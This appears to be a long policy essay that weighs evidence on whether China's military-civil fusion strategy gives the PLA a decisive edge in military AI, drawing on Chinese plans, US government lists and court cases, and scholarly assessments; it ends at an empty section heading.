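# Does military-civil fusion give China a decisive advantage in military AI?

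## What military-civil fusion is and what a decisive advantage would mean

Military-civil fusion (*junmin ronghe*) is the Chinese Communist Party's strategy for joining China's civilian and defence economies so that each can draw on the other's technology, people, facilities and money. Xi Jinping, the party's general secretary, made it a national strategy in 2015, and artificial intelligence has been among its priority fields since 2017. The strategy serves China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Many other countries, including the United States, also share resources between defence and commercial industry, a practice generally called civil-military integration. Some translators use that term for the Chinese strategy too, so two English versions of the same Chinese document can appear to describe different policies.

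Spin-on is when civilian technology moves into military use, as when an army buys image-recognition software that a company wrote for shops. Spin-off is the reverse. For example, BeiDou, China's satellite navigation system, began as a military system in the 2000s and now has commercial uses around the world (Tobin, Goldman and Kurata, 2024, *Beyond Fusion*). Spin-on matters more for AI because companies and universities do so much of the leading work.

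*China's Efforts in Civil-Military Integration* (Cheung and Hagt, 2020) places such activities on a scale. At the bottom, the civilian and defence economies are completely separate. Spin-on and spin-off are partway up. Above them, civilian firms take part in defence projects, and at the top the two economies have merged into one industrial base that can produce for either customer as needed. Cheung and Hagt treat that top level as a long-term aspiration, so "fusion" is the name of a goal, not a description of how Chinese industry already works.

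### From consumer goods to a national strategy

From the 1950s to the 1970s, China's Communist leaders kept the military and civilian economies separate to keep weapons work secret and give it first call on resources. Deng Xiaoping inherited a large defence industry with falling orders, and in the 1980s he shifted much of it to making civilian goods. This policy, known as defence conversion, kept the factories working. But they mostly made low-technology consumer products in competition with civilian firms, and little technology flowed back to military production.

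Deng's successors, Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao, gradually lowered the barriers by letting civilian firms compete for some military orders and letting defence firms raise money on the capital markets. Hu also adopted the present name, calling in his report to the 2007 party congress for a path of "military-civilian fusion with Chinese characteristics". *China's Evolving Conception of Civil-Military Collaboration*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies this as the phrase's first authoritative use as a guiding principle. Hu's efforts then stalled. Cheung and Hagt blame poor coordination among the top decision-making bodies, inadequate rules for transferring technology, weak protection of intellectual property, and a lack of common technical standards across military and civilian industry.

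Until 2015, mid-level officials ran the policy as one industrial programme among many. In March of that year, Xi declared it a national strategy, and the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, approved the decision a year later. In January 2017, he set up a central commission to direct it and became its chair. Provincial governments created their own commissions.

Why did Xi want it so much? Lafferty (2019), in *Civil-Military Integration and PLA Reforms*, traces the motive to the Gulf War of 1991, which persuaded Chinese strategists that technology decides modern wars. Advanced weapons were also becoming very expensive. Chinese leaders did not want to pay for them by raising the defence budget steeply, partly because they believed that trying to match US military spending had helped to ruin the Soviet Union. Sharing civilian resources looked like a cheaper way to keep up. Chinese analysts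 added that new technology now tends to start in the civilian sector, and they regularly claim that over 80 per cent of the technologies in leading powers' military equipment have civilian uses as well. (Lafferty reports that figure as theirs; it is not a measurement of his own.)

Officials have four main instruments for bringing civilian suppliers and the PLA together:

- Supplier licences: the certificates that a firm needs before it can take on military work. Reform means making them quicker and easier to get.
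- Procurement reform: changes to how the PLA states its needs, chooses suppliers and sets standards.
- Guidance funds: government-sponsored investment funds meant to draw other capital into priority fields.
- Joint laboratories, in which civilian and military researchers work together.

By late 2018, according to Cheung and Hagt, China had more than 2,000 guidance funds, with a combined target of 12.3 trillion yuan ($1.89 trillion). This figure needs care because it was a target and covered every kind of industry. Funds dedicated to military-civil fusion came to a little over 260 billion yuan, about $40 billion. For most of the others, Cheung and Hagt could not tell how much went to defence work.

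In 2016, for example, a national marine science laboratory in Qingdao and the PLA Navy Submarine Academy founded a joint laboratory. *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion* (Martinson, 2026) describes how its members have fitted underwater gliders with acoustic sensors to help hunt submarines.

### What Chinese leaders have ordered in AI, and what they report

China's founding document for AI is the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council, the country's cabinet, issued in July 2017. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) gives its three deadlines. By 2020 China was to be in step with the most advanced countries. By 2025 some of its AI was to lead the world, and AI was to be widely used in several fields, including defence. By 2030 China was to be the world's primary centre of AI innovation.

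One short section of the plan concerns the armed forces. The State Council orders regular channels of communication among research institutes, universities, companies and the military industry. It wants AI to support command and decision-making, "military deduction" (a literal translation of the Chinese term for wargaming and simulation) and defence equipment. Civilian researchers are to take part in major defence AI projects, and all kinds of AI technology should become "quickly embedded" in defence innovation. The civilian and military sides are to share research facilities and develop common standards. Local governments followed with their own plans, including the *Tianjin Municipal Action Plan for Military-Civil Fusion Special Projects in Intelligent Technology*, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has translated.

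These are all instructions, and the State Council itself conceded that China still lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips.

Reports of results are fewer, and they mostly concern fields other than AI. *The 13th Five-Year Special Plan for S&T Military-Civil Fusion Development*, a 2017 plan translated by CSET, lists fusion's successes up to then: crewed spaceflight and lunar exploration, BeiDou, earth-observation systems, the Tianhe-2 supercomputer, a satellite launcher and a quantum communication satellite. These are real achievements, but they are large projects under state direction, and a PLA university led the development of the Tianhe machines. None is a case of the PLA adopting a private company's AI. In the same plan, officials admitted that fusion lacked overall design and coordination, that incentives were insufficient, and that they had no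 clear criteria for judging whether technology was moving between the military and civilian sectors.

In 2018, You Zheng, a vice president of Tsinghua University in Beijing, one of China's leading universities, gave a more specific account of AI work. *Tsinghua's Approach to Military-Civil Fusion in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a translation published by CNAS, another Washington think tank, contains this account. You Zheng reported that a Tsinghua team had taken on a project in AI for combat operations in which humans and machines cooperate. The science and technology arm of the Central Military Commission, the body that commands the PLA, provided more than 100 million yuan (about $15 million). By this account, military money reached one of the country's best civilian AI groups. You Zheng listed advances in learning theory and competition prizes among the results, but did not mention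 any system in military service.

### Why the phrase faded

The phrase "military-civil fusion" has disappeared from China's five-year plans, but that does not by itself show that the strategy has ended. CSIS counted four uses in the plan for 2011–2015 and ten in the next. The outlines for the two plans since then, published in 2021 and 2026, have none. Martinson dates the phrase's last appearance in the government's annual work report to 2019, which also seems to be the last year Xi used it in public.

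Martinson's explanation is that the name had become a liability. By 2019, senior US officials were attacking the policy in speeches. In 2020, the Trump administration restricted entry for students and researchers linked to the policy, as well as US investment in companies that supported the PLA. Chinese firms had their own reasons to keep quiet. The Wire China's *China's Military-Civil Defusion* (2024) describes listed companies obscuring the name of a major state fund that invests in technologies with both military and civilian uses.

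Organizations responsible for military-civil fusion kept working after the phrase fell out of public use. The party charter still listed fusion among its strategies after the 2022 revision. Martinson found provincial fusion offices still at work, including one in Shandong that was operating in 2025, and an appendix to a Guangdong provincial document that mentions a forthcoming five-year fusion plan, which has not been published. The Qingdao laboratory dropped "fusion" from its name but continued the same research. This is strong evidence that Chinese leaders hid the policy rather than abandoning it. Martinson also infers that an unpublished national fusion plan "almost certainly" exists, which is plausible but rests mainly on the Guangdong appendix. The fusion offices may also achieve little, even if they remain open.

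Where the old phrase has gone, official documents tend to have a longer one: the "integrated national strategic system and capabilities". It was not new. Xi had named such a system as a central goal of fusion in 2015, and Tobin and colleagues quote party theorists who in late 2017 called it the end goal of the whole effort. What it adds is breadth. Fusion joins two economies, while the integrated system is supposed to let the party mobilize all the resources of state and society, including infrastructure, emergency services and reserves, in peace as well as war. (Cheung shortens the name to National Strategic Integration and regards the policy as overlapping with fusion.)

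That is the language of the current five-year plan, whose outline China's legislature approved on 12 March 2026, according to the State Council of China. EUCLERA, an EU-funded project on Chinese legal reform, has translated it as *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*. The chapter on the integrated system reads much like a fusion policy, though it doesn't use the name. The planners want closer alignment of military and civilian policy, better management of equipment procurement, common standards, and infrastructure that meets defence requirements. They also promise to improve the channel through which the military adopts advanced civilian technology. A neighbouring chapter covers the PLA's own modernization, including "intelligentization", its term for bringing AI and autonomy into its forces and command. The planners call for faster development of unmanned and intelligent combat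 forces, and of ways to counter an enemy's. Neither chapter has a numerical target for AI or for civilian suppliers.

Tang examines that channel for civilian technology in *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power*. The Chinese text calls it a "green channel", meaning an expedited route, and no earlier five-year plan under Xi had mentioned one. Tang takes it as a sign of trouble, since officials would hardly need an expedited route if the ordinary one worked. In 2019 the PLA's own newspaper was warning of slow or stalled progress in some regions, and in 2025 officials were still reforming supplier certification. The lack of common standards goes back further, to Hu's government. The State Council ordered work on standards for AI in 2017, and planners were asking for common standards again in 2026.

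Tang thinks this plan could do better than earlier ones because Xi has backed it with binding regulations and purges of senior officers. Tang also thinks full implementation could greatly increase combat power. But the regulations Tang cites cover military theory, fuel supply, party discipline and litigation, not the purchase of civilian technology.

### Four tests

So the policy is real, it continues, and its managers keep reporting the same difficulties. Whether it gives China a decisive advantage in military AI is a much more demanding question. Fusion could improve the PLA a good deal and still leave it behind the US armed forces, or put it ahead by too little to matter. The claim of a decisive advantage needs a yes to each of four questions:

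1. Access: does the PLA get access to civilian AI?
2. Fielding: does it turn that access into fielded systems, meaning equipment and software that its units actually use?
3. Comparison: does it do so better than the United States?
4. Decision: would the difference decide a war?

Access is the easiest to show, but it is also the easiest to overrate. A contract with a private AI company is evidence of access, and so is the Tsinghua grant. But some access doesn't depend on fusion. The PLA can use open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, without a commission, a guidance fund or the developer's consent. Foreign armed forces can use the same models.

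Fielding an AI system requires more than a research project or a purchase order. Somebody has to adapt the software to military data and equipment, test it, maintain it and train people to use it. Official plans are poor evidence of fielding because they record what leaders want. Purchase records are better evidence, and reports of units using a system in exercises or operations would be better still.

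A fair comparison uses the same measure for both countries, rather than comparing one country's ambitions with the other's practice. The United States also has civil-military integration. Lafferty notes that Chinese analysts often took the American version as their model, believing that it had eased the burden of US military spending.

The last test, decision, is the hardest to settle without a war, and Chinese military thought makes it harder. The analysts Lafferty cites see war between major powers as a contest between entire systems, in which political, economic, scientific and cultural strength all count. On that view, a lead in AI would matter through its effect on everything else, from finding targets to moving supplies, and an opponent could offset it with strength elsewhere. On the same view, fusion could give China a decisive advantage outside military AI, for example by helping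 it win a war through its shipyards, because fusion also covers shipbuilding, satellites and mobilization.

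## The case that fusion gives China an advantage

The best-known American warning about Chinese AI comes from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress set up in 2018 and which delivered its final report in March 2021. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, was vice chair. In their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, they called China "an AI peer in many areas and an AI leader in some applications" and wrote that the US government was far from ready to use AI.

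NSCAI's chapter *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation* said that the leading indexes still generally put the United States ahead in AI, but that the gap was closing quickly and China had a reasonable chance of becoming the leading centre of AI innovation within a decade. It said China had moved faster and with more determination, under a set of plans for ministries, universities and companies. *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race*, an article in The Nation, quotes the commission's warning that China hopes to offset American superiority in conventional weapons by "leapfrogging" to a new generation of technology.

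The commissioners were more careful about fusion than many who cite them. They rejected "China-style 'military-civil fusion'" and central economic planning as models for the United States, but they wanted much more direction from Washington, including a Technology Competitiveness Council under the vice president and a national technology strategy. Schmidt and Work also asked for $40 billion for AI research. None of this implies that fusion works. The commissioners worried mainly about how good China's civilian AI was and how slowly their own government was adopting the technology. Schmidt and Work described AI as "dual-use, often open-source, and diffusing rapidly". That weakens the case that fusion gives China a special advantage, because a country gains less from an elaborate system for passing a technology to its army if the technology spreads to everyone.

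Schmidt has since become more worried about China's pace. In December 2024 he told the ABC programme *This Week* that he had thought the United States was a couple of years ahead, but China had caught up in the previous six months. In an essay for *The New York Times* in August 2025, he and Selina Xu argued that Chinese companies were putting AI to everyday use while Silicon Valley fixated on superhuman machines. Armed forces tend to struggle with applying technology, but commercial success with apps and factory robots doesn't show that the PLA can buy and use AI equally well.

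### From speeches to law

Unlike the commissioners, officials in the first Trump administration claimed that fusion guaranteed China's military access to civilian technology. Christopher Ford, then an assistant secretary of state, argued in 2018 that if China could get a technology and its officials thought it useful to the military, the military would have it, "pretty much no matter what". In January 2020 Mike Pompeo, the secretary of state, said in San Francisco that Chinese companies and researchers must share technology with the armed forces "under penalty of law".

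In May 2020, President Trump barred many Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering the United States if they had ties to an institution that "implements or supports" the fusion strategy. Undergraduates were exempt. For the ban, Trump defined fusion as the acquisition and diversion of foreign technology. Such acquisition is part of what worries Washington, but most of the Chinese policy concerns linking China's own industries.

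The Pentagon has used a broader definition in its annual reports to Congress on China's military, and much of what it covers has little to do with AI. In the December 2024 edition, the Pentagon divided fusion into six efforts. Three concern industry, technology and skilled people. The others concern building military requirements into civilian infrastructure, using civilian logistics and preparing the whole country for mobilization.

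The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, devoted a section of its 2019 annual report to fusion in AI, new materials and energy storage. The report described a whole-of-society effort and warned that fusion was so broad and opaque that ordinary academic and business partnerships with China could end up helping the PLA. This claim is more cautious than Pompeo's, since a partnership that could help the PLA may never do so. By November 2024 the commission's first recommendation was a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of thinking.

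Together these statements form one argument: China's civilian AI is strong, the state can compel any company or university to share it, what they share reaches the PLA, and the United States cannot match this because its companies can refuse. Few people dispute the first claim. Testing the last requires comparing the two systems, but it is easy to see why some Americans believe it. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a federal judge struck down the Pentagon's blacklisting of the AI company Anthropic, after months of dispute over how the military could use its models. It is hard to imagine a Chinese company winning such a case against the PLA.

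That leaves compulsion and delivery. Fusion cannot give the PLA ready access to civilian AI unless both claims hold, or unless companies share willingly.

### Can the state compel companies to share?

The law usually cited to support Pompeo's point is the National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 obliges organizations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. This duty is sweeping, but it concerns intelligence, not weapons development. A 2010 law on defence mobilization lets the state requisition civilian property, with compensation, once it has ordered a mobilization. Neither law puts a standing duty on every company to hand its technology to the army.

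That point carries little weight, because the party has many ways to pressure a company without using a statute. In November 2020 Chinese regulators stopped the stock-market flotation of Ant Group, the financial affiliate of the internet company Alibaba, days before it was due. Five months later they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan. A company that has been through this has reason to comply with an official request, whatever Article 7 requires. So the state surely *can* compel a particular firm.

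An official can order a company to hand over a model or a database to the PLA, but it is much harder to make its engineers spend years adapting that model to sonar recordings or radar images, and do it well. Chinese policy also suggests that officials don't regard compulsion as enough, since they offer money through guidance funds, simplify supplier licences and, in the latest five-year plan, promise an expedited route for civilian technology.

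Elsa Kania, an American scholar of the PLA, has shifted her view of fusion over several years. In *Battlefield Singularity* (CNAS, 2017), she judged that China had become a true peer competitor in AI and expected fusion to help the PLA draw on civilian advances. By 2019 she was stressing how much Chinese planners were borrowing from American practice. In *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), she and Lorand Laskai argued that fusion was still largely an aspiration, and that US officials were overstating both its reach and the obligation on companies to take part. They didn't dismiss fusion, and they thought it deserved a more precise response. In testimony in 2023, Kania accepted that the state could coerce companies but thought coercion unlikely to be "a systemic or scalable solution".

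Kania's view changed less than it may seem, because in 2017 she was writing mostly about what fusion might make possible, and later she had several years of results to examine. Her 2023 point is also open to a reasonable objection. If the most valuable AI comes from a handful of laboratories, the PLA could rely on five or six of them and may not need a method that scales to thousands of companies. The PLA would still have to turn the laboratories' work into equipment, and their best engineers might be reluctant to help.

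### Does civilian research reach the PLA?

People who think fusion gives China an advantage often cite two databases from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra. Alex Joske launched the older one, *The China Defence Universities Tracker*, in 2019. It covers about 160 institutions, including civilian universities, PLA academies and the big defence conglomerates. ASPI's researchers checked each institution for things such as defence laboratories, security clearances for secret work, formal ties to the defence industry and a record of espionage. They then rated, from low to very high, the risk that foreign collaboration with it would benefit China's armed forces or security agencies.

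Twenty civilian universities were rated very high risk. They include the Seven Sons of National Defence, seven universities with long-standing ties to the PLA and the defence industry. Joske found that more than 10,000 of the Seven Sons' graduates were entering the defence sector in a year, about 30 per cent of those who found jobs. This is some of the best evidence that fusion gives China an advantage, because engineers who take jobs at a missile institute bring their knowledge with them without any official having to compel them.

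Still, ASPI designed the ratings to help foreign universities and governments decide how carefully to check a Chinese partner, so it makes sense to count a possible benefit to the PLA as a risk. Each rating also applies to a whole institution, so a cancer researcher gets the same one as a colleague who works on guidance systems. A project can also fail at any point between a defence laboratory and a fielded weapon, and the tracker doesn't follow projects that far.

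ASPI's *Critical Technology Tracker*, which began in 2023, measures each country's share of the most-cited 10% of scientific papers on each technology from the previous five years, according to where the authors are based. In the August 2024 edition, China had the largest share in 57 of 64 technologies, up from three two decades earlier. The United States kept its lead in a few fields, including natural language processing, the branch of AI behind chatbots.

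That remarkable rise supports the claim that Chinese civilian science is strong, but it is weak evidence about the PLA. Armed forces keep their most important work out of journals, and leading companies also hold back much of what they know. Researchers tend to cite colleagues in their own country, which raises citation counts for countries with large scientific communities. Published papers are also open to everyone, so the Pentagon's engineers can read a highly cited Chinese paper on drone swarms as easily as the PLA's can.

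### The companies on the Pentagon's list

The US government also names particular companies. Section 1260H of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2021 requires the Pentagon to publish an annual list of "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States. A company can be listed for being a "military-civil fusion contributor", and Judge Garcia's opinion in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026) describes how that category has expanded. At first it included companies that knowingly received government help through science and technology efforts begun by China's military planners. In 2024 Congress added, among others, companies "affiliated with" the PLA or with SASAC, the commission that holds the state's stakes in its largest firms. It also added winners of China's "Single Champion" award, which goes to leading manufacturers in specialized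 markets. Companies on the list cannot sell to the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security.

The current list, from June 2026, has 188 entities (Didi Tang, Associated Press, *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department*, 2026), 65 of them new (WilmerHale, *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List*, 2026). Congress now requires the Pentagon to publish its reason for listing each company, so outsiders can see what it is prepared to state openly about China's AI firms. The reasons below come from the Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026). MIIT is the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, SASTIND is the agency that oversees the defence industry, and "Little Giant" is a government award for promising specialized firms.

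| Company | Known for | Ties the Pentagon gives as its reason |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Online retail, cloud computing, AI models | SASAC (indirect), MIIT |
| Baidu | Search, AI models | SASAC (indirect), MIIT |
| SenseTime | Image recognition | SASAC (indirect), MIIT |
| Tencent | Social media, games | PLA (indirect) |
| Yitu | Image recognition | SASAC, MIIT, SASTIND and PLA (all indirect) |
| CloudWalk | Facial recognition | SASAC (indirect), "Little Giant" award |
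| Unitree | Robots | SASAC (indirect), "Little Giant" award |

The Pentagon doesn't name a product, a contract or a PLA unit for any of the seven companies, and it doesn't mention the PLA at all for Alibaba, Baidu and SenseTime. The published reasons do not show civilian AI reaching the armed forces, though the government may know more, since the law lets it keep part of its evidence classified.

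Alibaba went to court within weeks. Didi Tang reports that the company's petition said it has an independent board, holds no military licence and has no relationship with SASAC. It said it deals with MIIT because every company operating in China has to, and that "a regulator is not an affiliate." A spokesperson told the state-run Global Times that Alibaba was not part of any fusion strategy (*Alibaba sues US defense department over 1260H tag*, 2026). Baidu has also rejected its listing, and Tencent called its own first listing, in January 2025, "clearly a mistake". These denials deserve some caution, because a company with American investors would be unlikely to advertise work for the PLA. MIIT also does more than regulate telecoms, since it runs the Seven Sons and oversees SASTIND. Even so, Alibaba has a point, because every large technology company in China has a link to MIIT, so we can't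 use that link to identify which of them help the military.

As of the end of August 2026, the court had not decided whether Alibaba belongs on the list, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's record of *Alibaba Group Holding Limited v. United States Department of Defense*. Bloomberg's *Alibaba Wins Ruling on Lobbying Ban Tied to US Blacklisting* (2026) reports that Alibaba won on a separate issue in October, when the judge ordered the government to stop enforcing a rule barring the Pentagon from doing business with any firm that lobbies for Alibaba.

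Other companies' cases have gone further, and they give some idea of how good the Pentagon's evidence can be. WuXi AppTec is a drug-research company, not an AI firm, but the Pentagon relied on the same sort of reasoning: indirect ownership by SASAC and indirect affiliation with SASTIND and the PLA. In August 2026 a federal judge in Washington, James Boasberg, blocked the listing for the time being. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) summarizes what he found:

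- The Pentagon believed that AVIC, the state aircraft maker, held 5.32 per cent of WuXi. In fact an AVIC fund had put 5.32 per cent of its own portfolio into WuXi shares. AVIC's position was worth about $200,000, or roughly 0.001 per cent of the company.
- The link to SASTIND came from a list of approved drug studies, in which WuXi appeared only as an outside laboratory.
- The link to the PLA was a single study at a PLA hospital. A WuXi subsidiary had done laboratory work for it, and the applicant was a European drug company.

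Boasberg allowed the Pentagon to list WuXi again if it could describe the evidence accurately. Bureaucracy Times' *The Pentagon Mistook a Fund's Portfolio for a Company's Owner* (2026), a blog post from November, reports that the Pentagon has since removed the company under court order. This one case does not discredit the 187 other entries, but it is a reason not to accept "indirectly owned" or "indirectly affiliated" without checking the evidence when those terms are applied to an AI company.

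DJI, the world's largest maker of consumer drones, had a more mixed result. On 14 August 2026, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the Pentagon had enough evidence of state assistance. China's main economic planning agency had recognized DJI as a "National Enterprise Technology Center", a status that brings subsidies and tax breaks. DJI was one of 1,636 companies with that status, and it said the others included Volkswagen, Nissan and a Nokia venture. The judges did not think the Pentagon had to explain why it had left those companies off its list. The Pentagon had also concluded that DJI contributes to China's defence industry, but it had blacked out its entire explanation in the public version of its report. The lower court had supplied its own reasons for that conclusion, which it was not entitled to do, so the appeals court sent the case back. The lower court may now look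 at the classified evidence.

Four days later the same court ruled for Hesai, which makes laser sensors for self-driving cars. *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), also written by Garcia, held that the Pentagon should have shown the company its unclassified evidence and let it respond before listing it. The judges did not decide whether Hesai has ties to the PLA, and the company is on the June list as well.

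The Pentagon has also been inconsistent about which companies belong on its list. In February 2026 it published a very similar list and immediately withdrew it without explanation. According to WilmerHale, that version appeared to drop China's two big memory-chip makers, ChangXin and Yangtze Memory. Both were on the June list.

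## Why skeptics think China's system falls short, at home and beside the United States

Tai Ming Cheung, who directs the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC), has studied China's defence industry for decades. His doubts about fusion start with the industry's ownership. The state owns it, and Cheung and Hagt argued in 2020 that it is separate from the rest of the economy. In the United States, private companies build most weapons, and many also sell to civilian customers, so one company can combine military and civilian work.

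Authority over fusion is also split among military bodies, civilian ministries and provincial commissions. Cheung and Hagt found that the links between the civilian and military economies vary widely from place to place, depending on local politics and industry. Xi's central commission was supposed to fix this, but it only sets the overall plan, and the officials who choose suppliers and hand over test data answer to other bosses.

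Skeptics also point to the monopolies of the defence state-owned enterprises. These conglomerates, such as CETC (electronics) and NORINCO (land weapons), build most of China's weapons, so a private firm that wants military work often has to sell to one of them. Defence suppliers work in tiers. The main contractor delivers the whole weapon, first-tier suppliers provide major systems such as a radar, and third- and fourth-tier firms make components that go into other components. Cheung and Hagt found private firms mostly in those lower tiers and thought it "extremely rare" for one to reach the first or second. They expected only modest gains in efficiency and innovation while that lasted.

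Such an arrangement is probably worse for AI than for most technologies. A firm can make a good bearing without knowing much about the aircraft it goes into. A company that trains software to recognize ships needs the sensor recordings, has to know how crews will use the results, and must be able to change the software after trials. The main contractor controls most of that and has little commercial reason to share it with a possible rival. (Cheung and Hagt were describing the years before 2020. CSET's more recent contract records show many private firms selling AI to the PLA directly.)

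In *Innovate to Dominate* (2022), Cheung kept this diagnosis but did not conclude that China was failing. He estimated China's "techno-security burden", his term for the cost of all the organizations that work mainly or partly on national security, at 5–6 per cent of GDP, compared with 6–7 per cent for the United States. He thought China could sustain this burden for a long time, so on his account the trouble lies more in how the system works than in how much money it has.

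### A wartime pace, but not yet in AI

By May 2025 Cheung was writing with more alarm. In *Back to the Future* (Cheung 2025), he said that National Strategic Integration, the policy named in the current five-year plan, appeared to be "bigger, bolder, and broader" than military-civil fusion. He cites a PLA scholar who says Xi's fusion commission is in charge of the policy. Cheung also saw growing evidence that much of the defence industry, including shipbuilding, space and missiles, nuclear weapons, aviation and defence electronics, was working at a wartime pace.

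Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Indo-Pacific, said that China builds two submarines and six warships a year, while American yards build 1.4 submarines and 1.8 warships. China had roughly 180 nuclear warheads when Xi came to power, and by 2024 the Pentagon estimated that it had more than 600.

After this, it is hard to argue that China's state monopolies can't deliver, at least when they are making more and better versions of things they have made for decades. Cheung puts AI in a different category. He writes that shipbuilders and missile makers can extend what they already know to new work at sea and in space, but that cyber operations, AI and intelligentization will need "truly new industrial capabilities". His 2025 work therefore narrows the skeptical case without overturning it, because the old doubts about state industry still apply to AI, though no longer to ships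 and missiles.

Cheung notes that four officials with close ties to the defence industry joined the Politburo in 2022, making up nearly a fifth of its members and giving the industry its largest share ever. This is a sign of militarization, as Cheung says, but these officials also come from the world of big state firms and may not be eager to open it to newcomers. Cheung calls National Strategic Integration a "black box" that is still at an early stage. IGCC (2025) repeated the "bigger, bolder, and broader" judgement that December, but without the earlier qualifier "appears". The scale of the policy's ambition is well documented, but there is much less public evidence of what it has done.

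### Complaints from inside China

Chinese strategists have made similar criticisms for years. In 2017, researchers at the PLA's National Defence University estimated that China's level of civil-military integration was less than half that of the United States. People who want reform have a motive to make the gap look large, and Xi's strategy was only two years old at the time, but the low estimate came from within the PLA itself.

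*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), a CSET review, covers 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and concentrates on the 59 that discuss obstacles. PLA researchers and officers wrote 20 of these, defence-industry engineers and researchers 16, and academics at universities outside the PLA 12. Many of these writers believed that the PLA was behind the US military in developing and fielding AI. They worried about a shortage of high-end sensors, weak standards and testing, and how the PLA collects, manages and analyses its data. They also doubted that networks would survive a serious war and that commanders could trust the software not to fire on their own side.

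Fusion could fix only some of these problems. Civilian companies could help with sensors and with software for managing data. But they can't supply the military data itself, because only the PLA has it, and engineers without access to it can't do much about the rest. Commanders also can't rely on a civilian standard for image recognition to judge whether a targeting system is safe to use. However good China's AI companies become, the armed forces will still have to provide the data and determine whether their systems are safe.

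Bresnick acknowledges that his evidence has limits. It shows what the authors perceived, which may differ from what the PLA can do. Because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career, he also counted authors who urged China to develop a technology as believing that China lacked it. This is a sensible way to read a censored literature, but engineers in every army recommend improvements, even to technology they already have. The US military also appears to have some of the same problems, such as network security and untrustworthy AI. The articles stop at the end of 2022, before the current generation of AI models.

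In a 2026 article in a Communist Party newspaper, Major General Zhang Zhan called for a larger private role in military research and a greater voice for companies in working with the armed forces, Liu reports in *Private firms can help stop Western sanctions from 'strangling' China's military*. Zhang is political commissar of the National University of Defence Technology, the PLA university behind the Tianhe supercomputers. His main concern was Western restrictions on chips, machine tools and basic software, but he also listed AI among the fields he called a "breeding ground" for future combat power. Zhang wants fusion to succeed, which makes it more telling that he still thought companies needed more of a say eleven years after Xi made fusion a national strategy.

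### Is the United States any better?

These complaints don't show that China is behind, because the Pentagon could have the same troubles or worse ones. Many people outside China assume the Pentagon does. Founders of American defence-technology companies often say that China has fused civilian and military technology while America keeps them apart. Raj Shah and Christopher Kirchhoff, two early leaders of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys technology from commercial companies, say the same. European analysts took China's ambition seriously early on. In *Emerging Technology Dominance* (2018), Meia Nouwens of the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London and Helena Legarda of MERICS, a China research institute in Berlin, treated China's pursuit of dual-use technology as a challenge to Europe's economy and defence innovation.

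Shah and Kirchhoff's views deserve consideration because they spent years fighting the Pentagon's purchasing rules. The founders' views do too, though the founders are also selling the remedy they propose. But people with that experience know the American obstacles in detail and may know the Chinese system mostly from its plans.

In April 2025, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, compared China and the United States more fairly by applying the same measure to both. He looked at four channels through which the civilian and defence sectors can share resources: research, technology and know-how, facilities, and finance. Overall, he scored China at roughly a third of the US level.

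Under 0.1 per cent of China's private firms do defence work, compared with about 1 per cent in the United States. This comparison is crude because it counts a maker of food machinery the same as an AI laboratory. The small share of Chinese firms in defence could still include those that matter for military AI.

Patents track the movement of ideas more closely, because each one cites earlier inventions that bear on it. Civilian citations in defence patents therefore give some indication of spin-on, the military use of civilian technology. Ding found 2.9 civilian patents cited per Chinese defence patent and 9.3 per American one. Part of that gap may come from patent law, since US applicants must disclose relevant earlier work they know about, but this rule would need a large effect to explain a threefold difference.

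China does not lag behind the United States in the rate at which research transfers between the civilian and military sectors. This fits Joske's finding that thousands of graduates of the Seven Sons of National Defence, a group of seven universities, go into the defence industry. China's universities seem to be better connected to its armed forces than its companies are, and this is an exception to the skeptical case.

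### What happens to the guidance-fund money

Finance is where the Chinese figures sound most alarming, but Ding's calculation starts with much less than the trillions of yuan in the funds' targets: the $17.5 billion that the relevant funds raise in a year. He then supposes that 25 per cent goes to dual-use technology, that the funds actually spend 25 per cent of this, and that 25 per cent of what they spend comes from defence sources:

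$17.5 billion × 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25 ≈ $0.27 billion

He compares the Chinese total with $4 billion from a single American programme. If each share is 50 per cent instead, the Chinese total rises to about $2.2 billion, still only a little over half the American figure.

The shares are assumptions, and the result depends heavily on them because they are multiplied together. China would match the American programme if all three were about 61 per cent, and at 75 per cent it would be well ahead, with $7.4 billion. Shares that high seem unlikely for all three steps at once, since such funds normally leave money unspent. The calculation shows how much the total can shrink over the three steps, but it is less convincing as an estimate of the true amount.

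A more serious problem with the measure as a whole is that some of Ding's Chinese figures date from 2007 to 2013, before Xi made fusion a national strategy. They describe the system the strategy was meant to repair, so we can't use them to judge whether it worked. Ding's "a third" and the National Defence University's "less than half" appear to agree, but both may largely reflect the situation Xi inherited. None of the figures is specific to AI, either. It seems that China started a long way behind the United States in civil-military integration, and that nobody has shown it catching up.

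### Spreading a technology and inventing it

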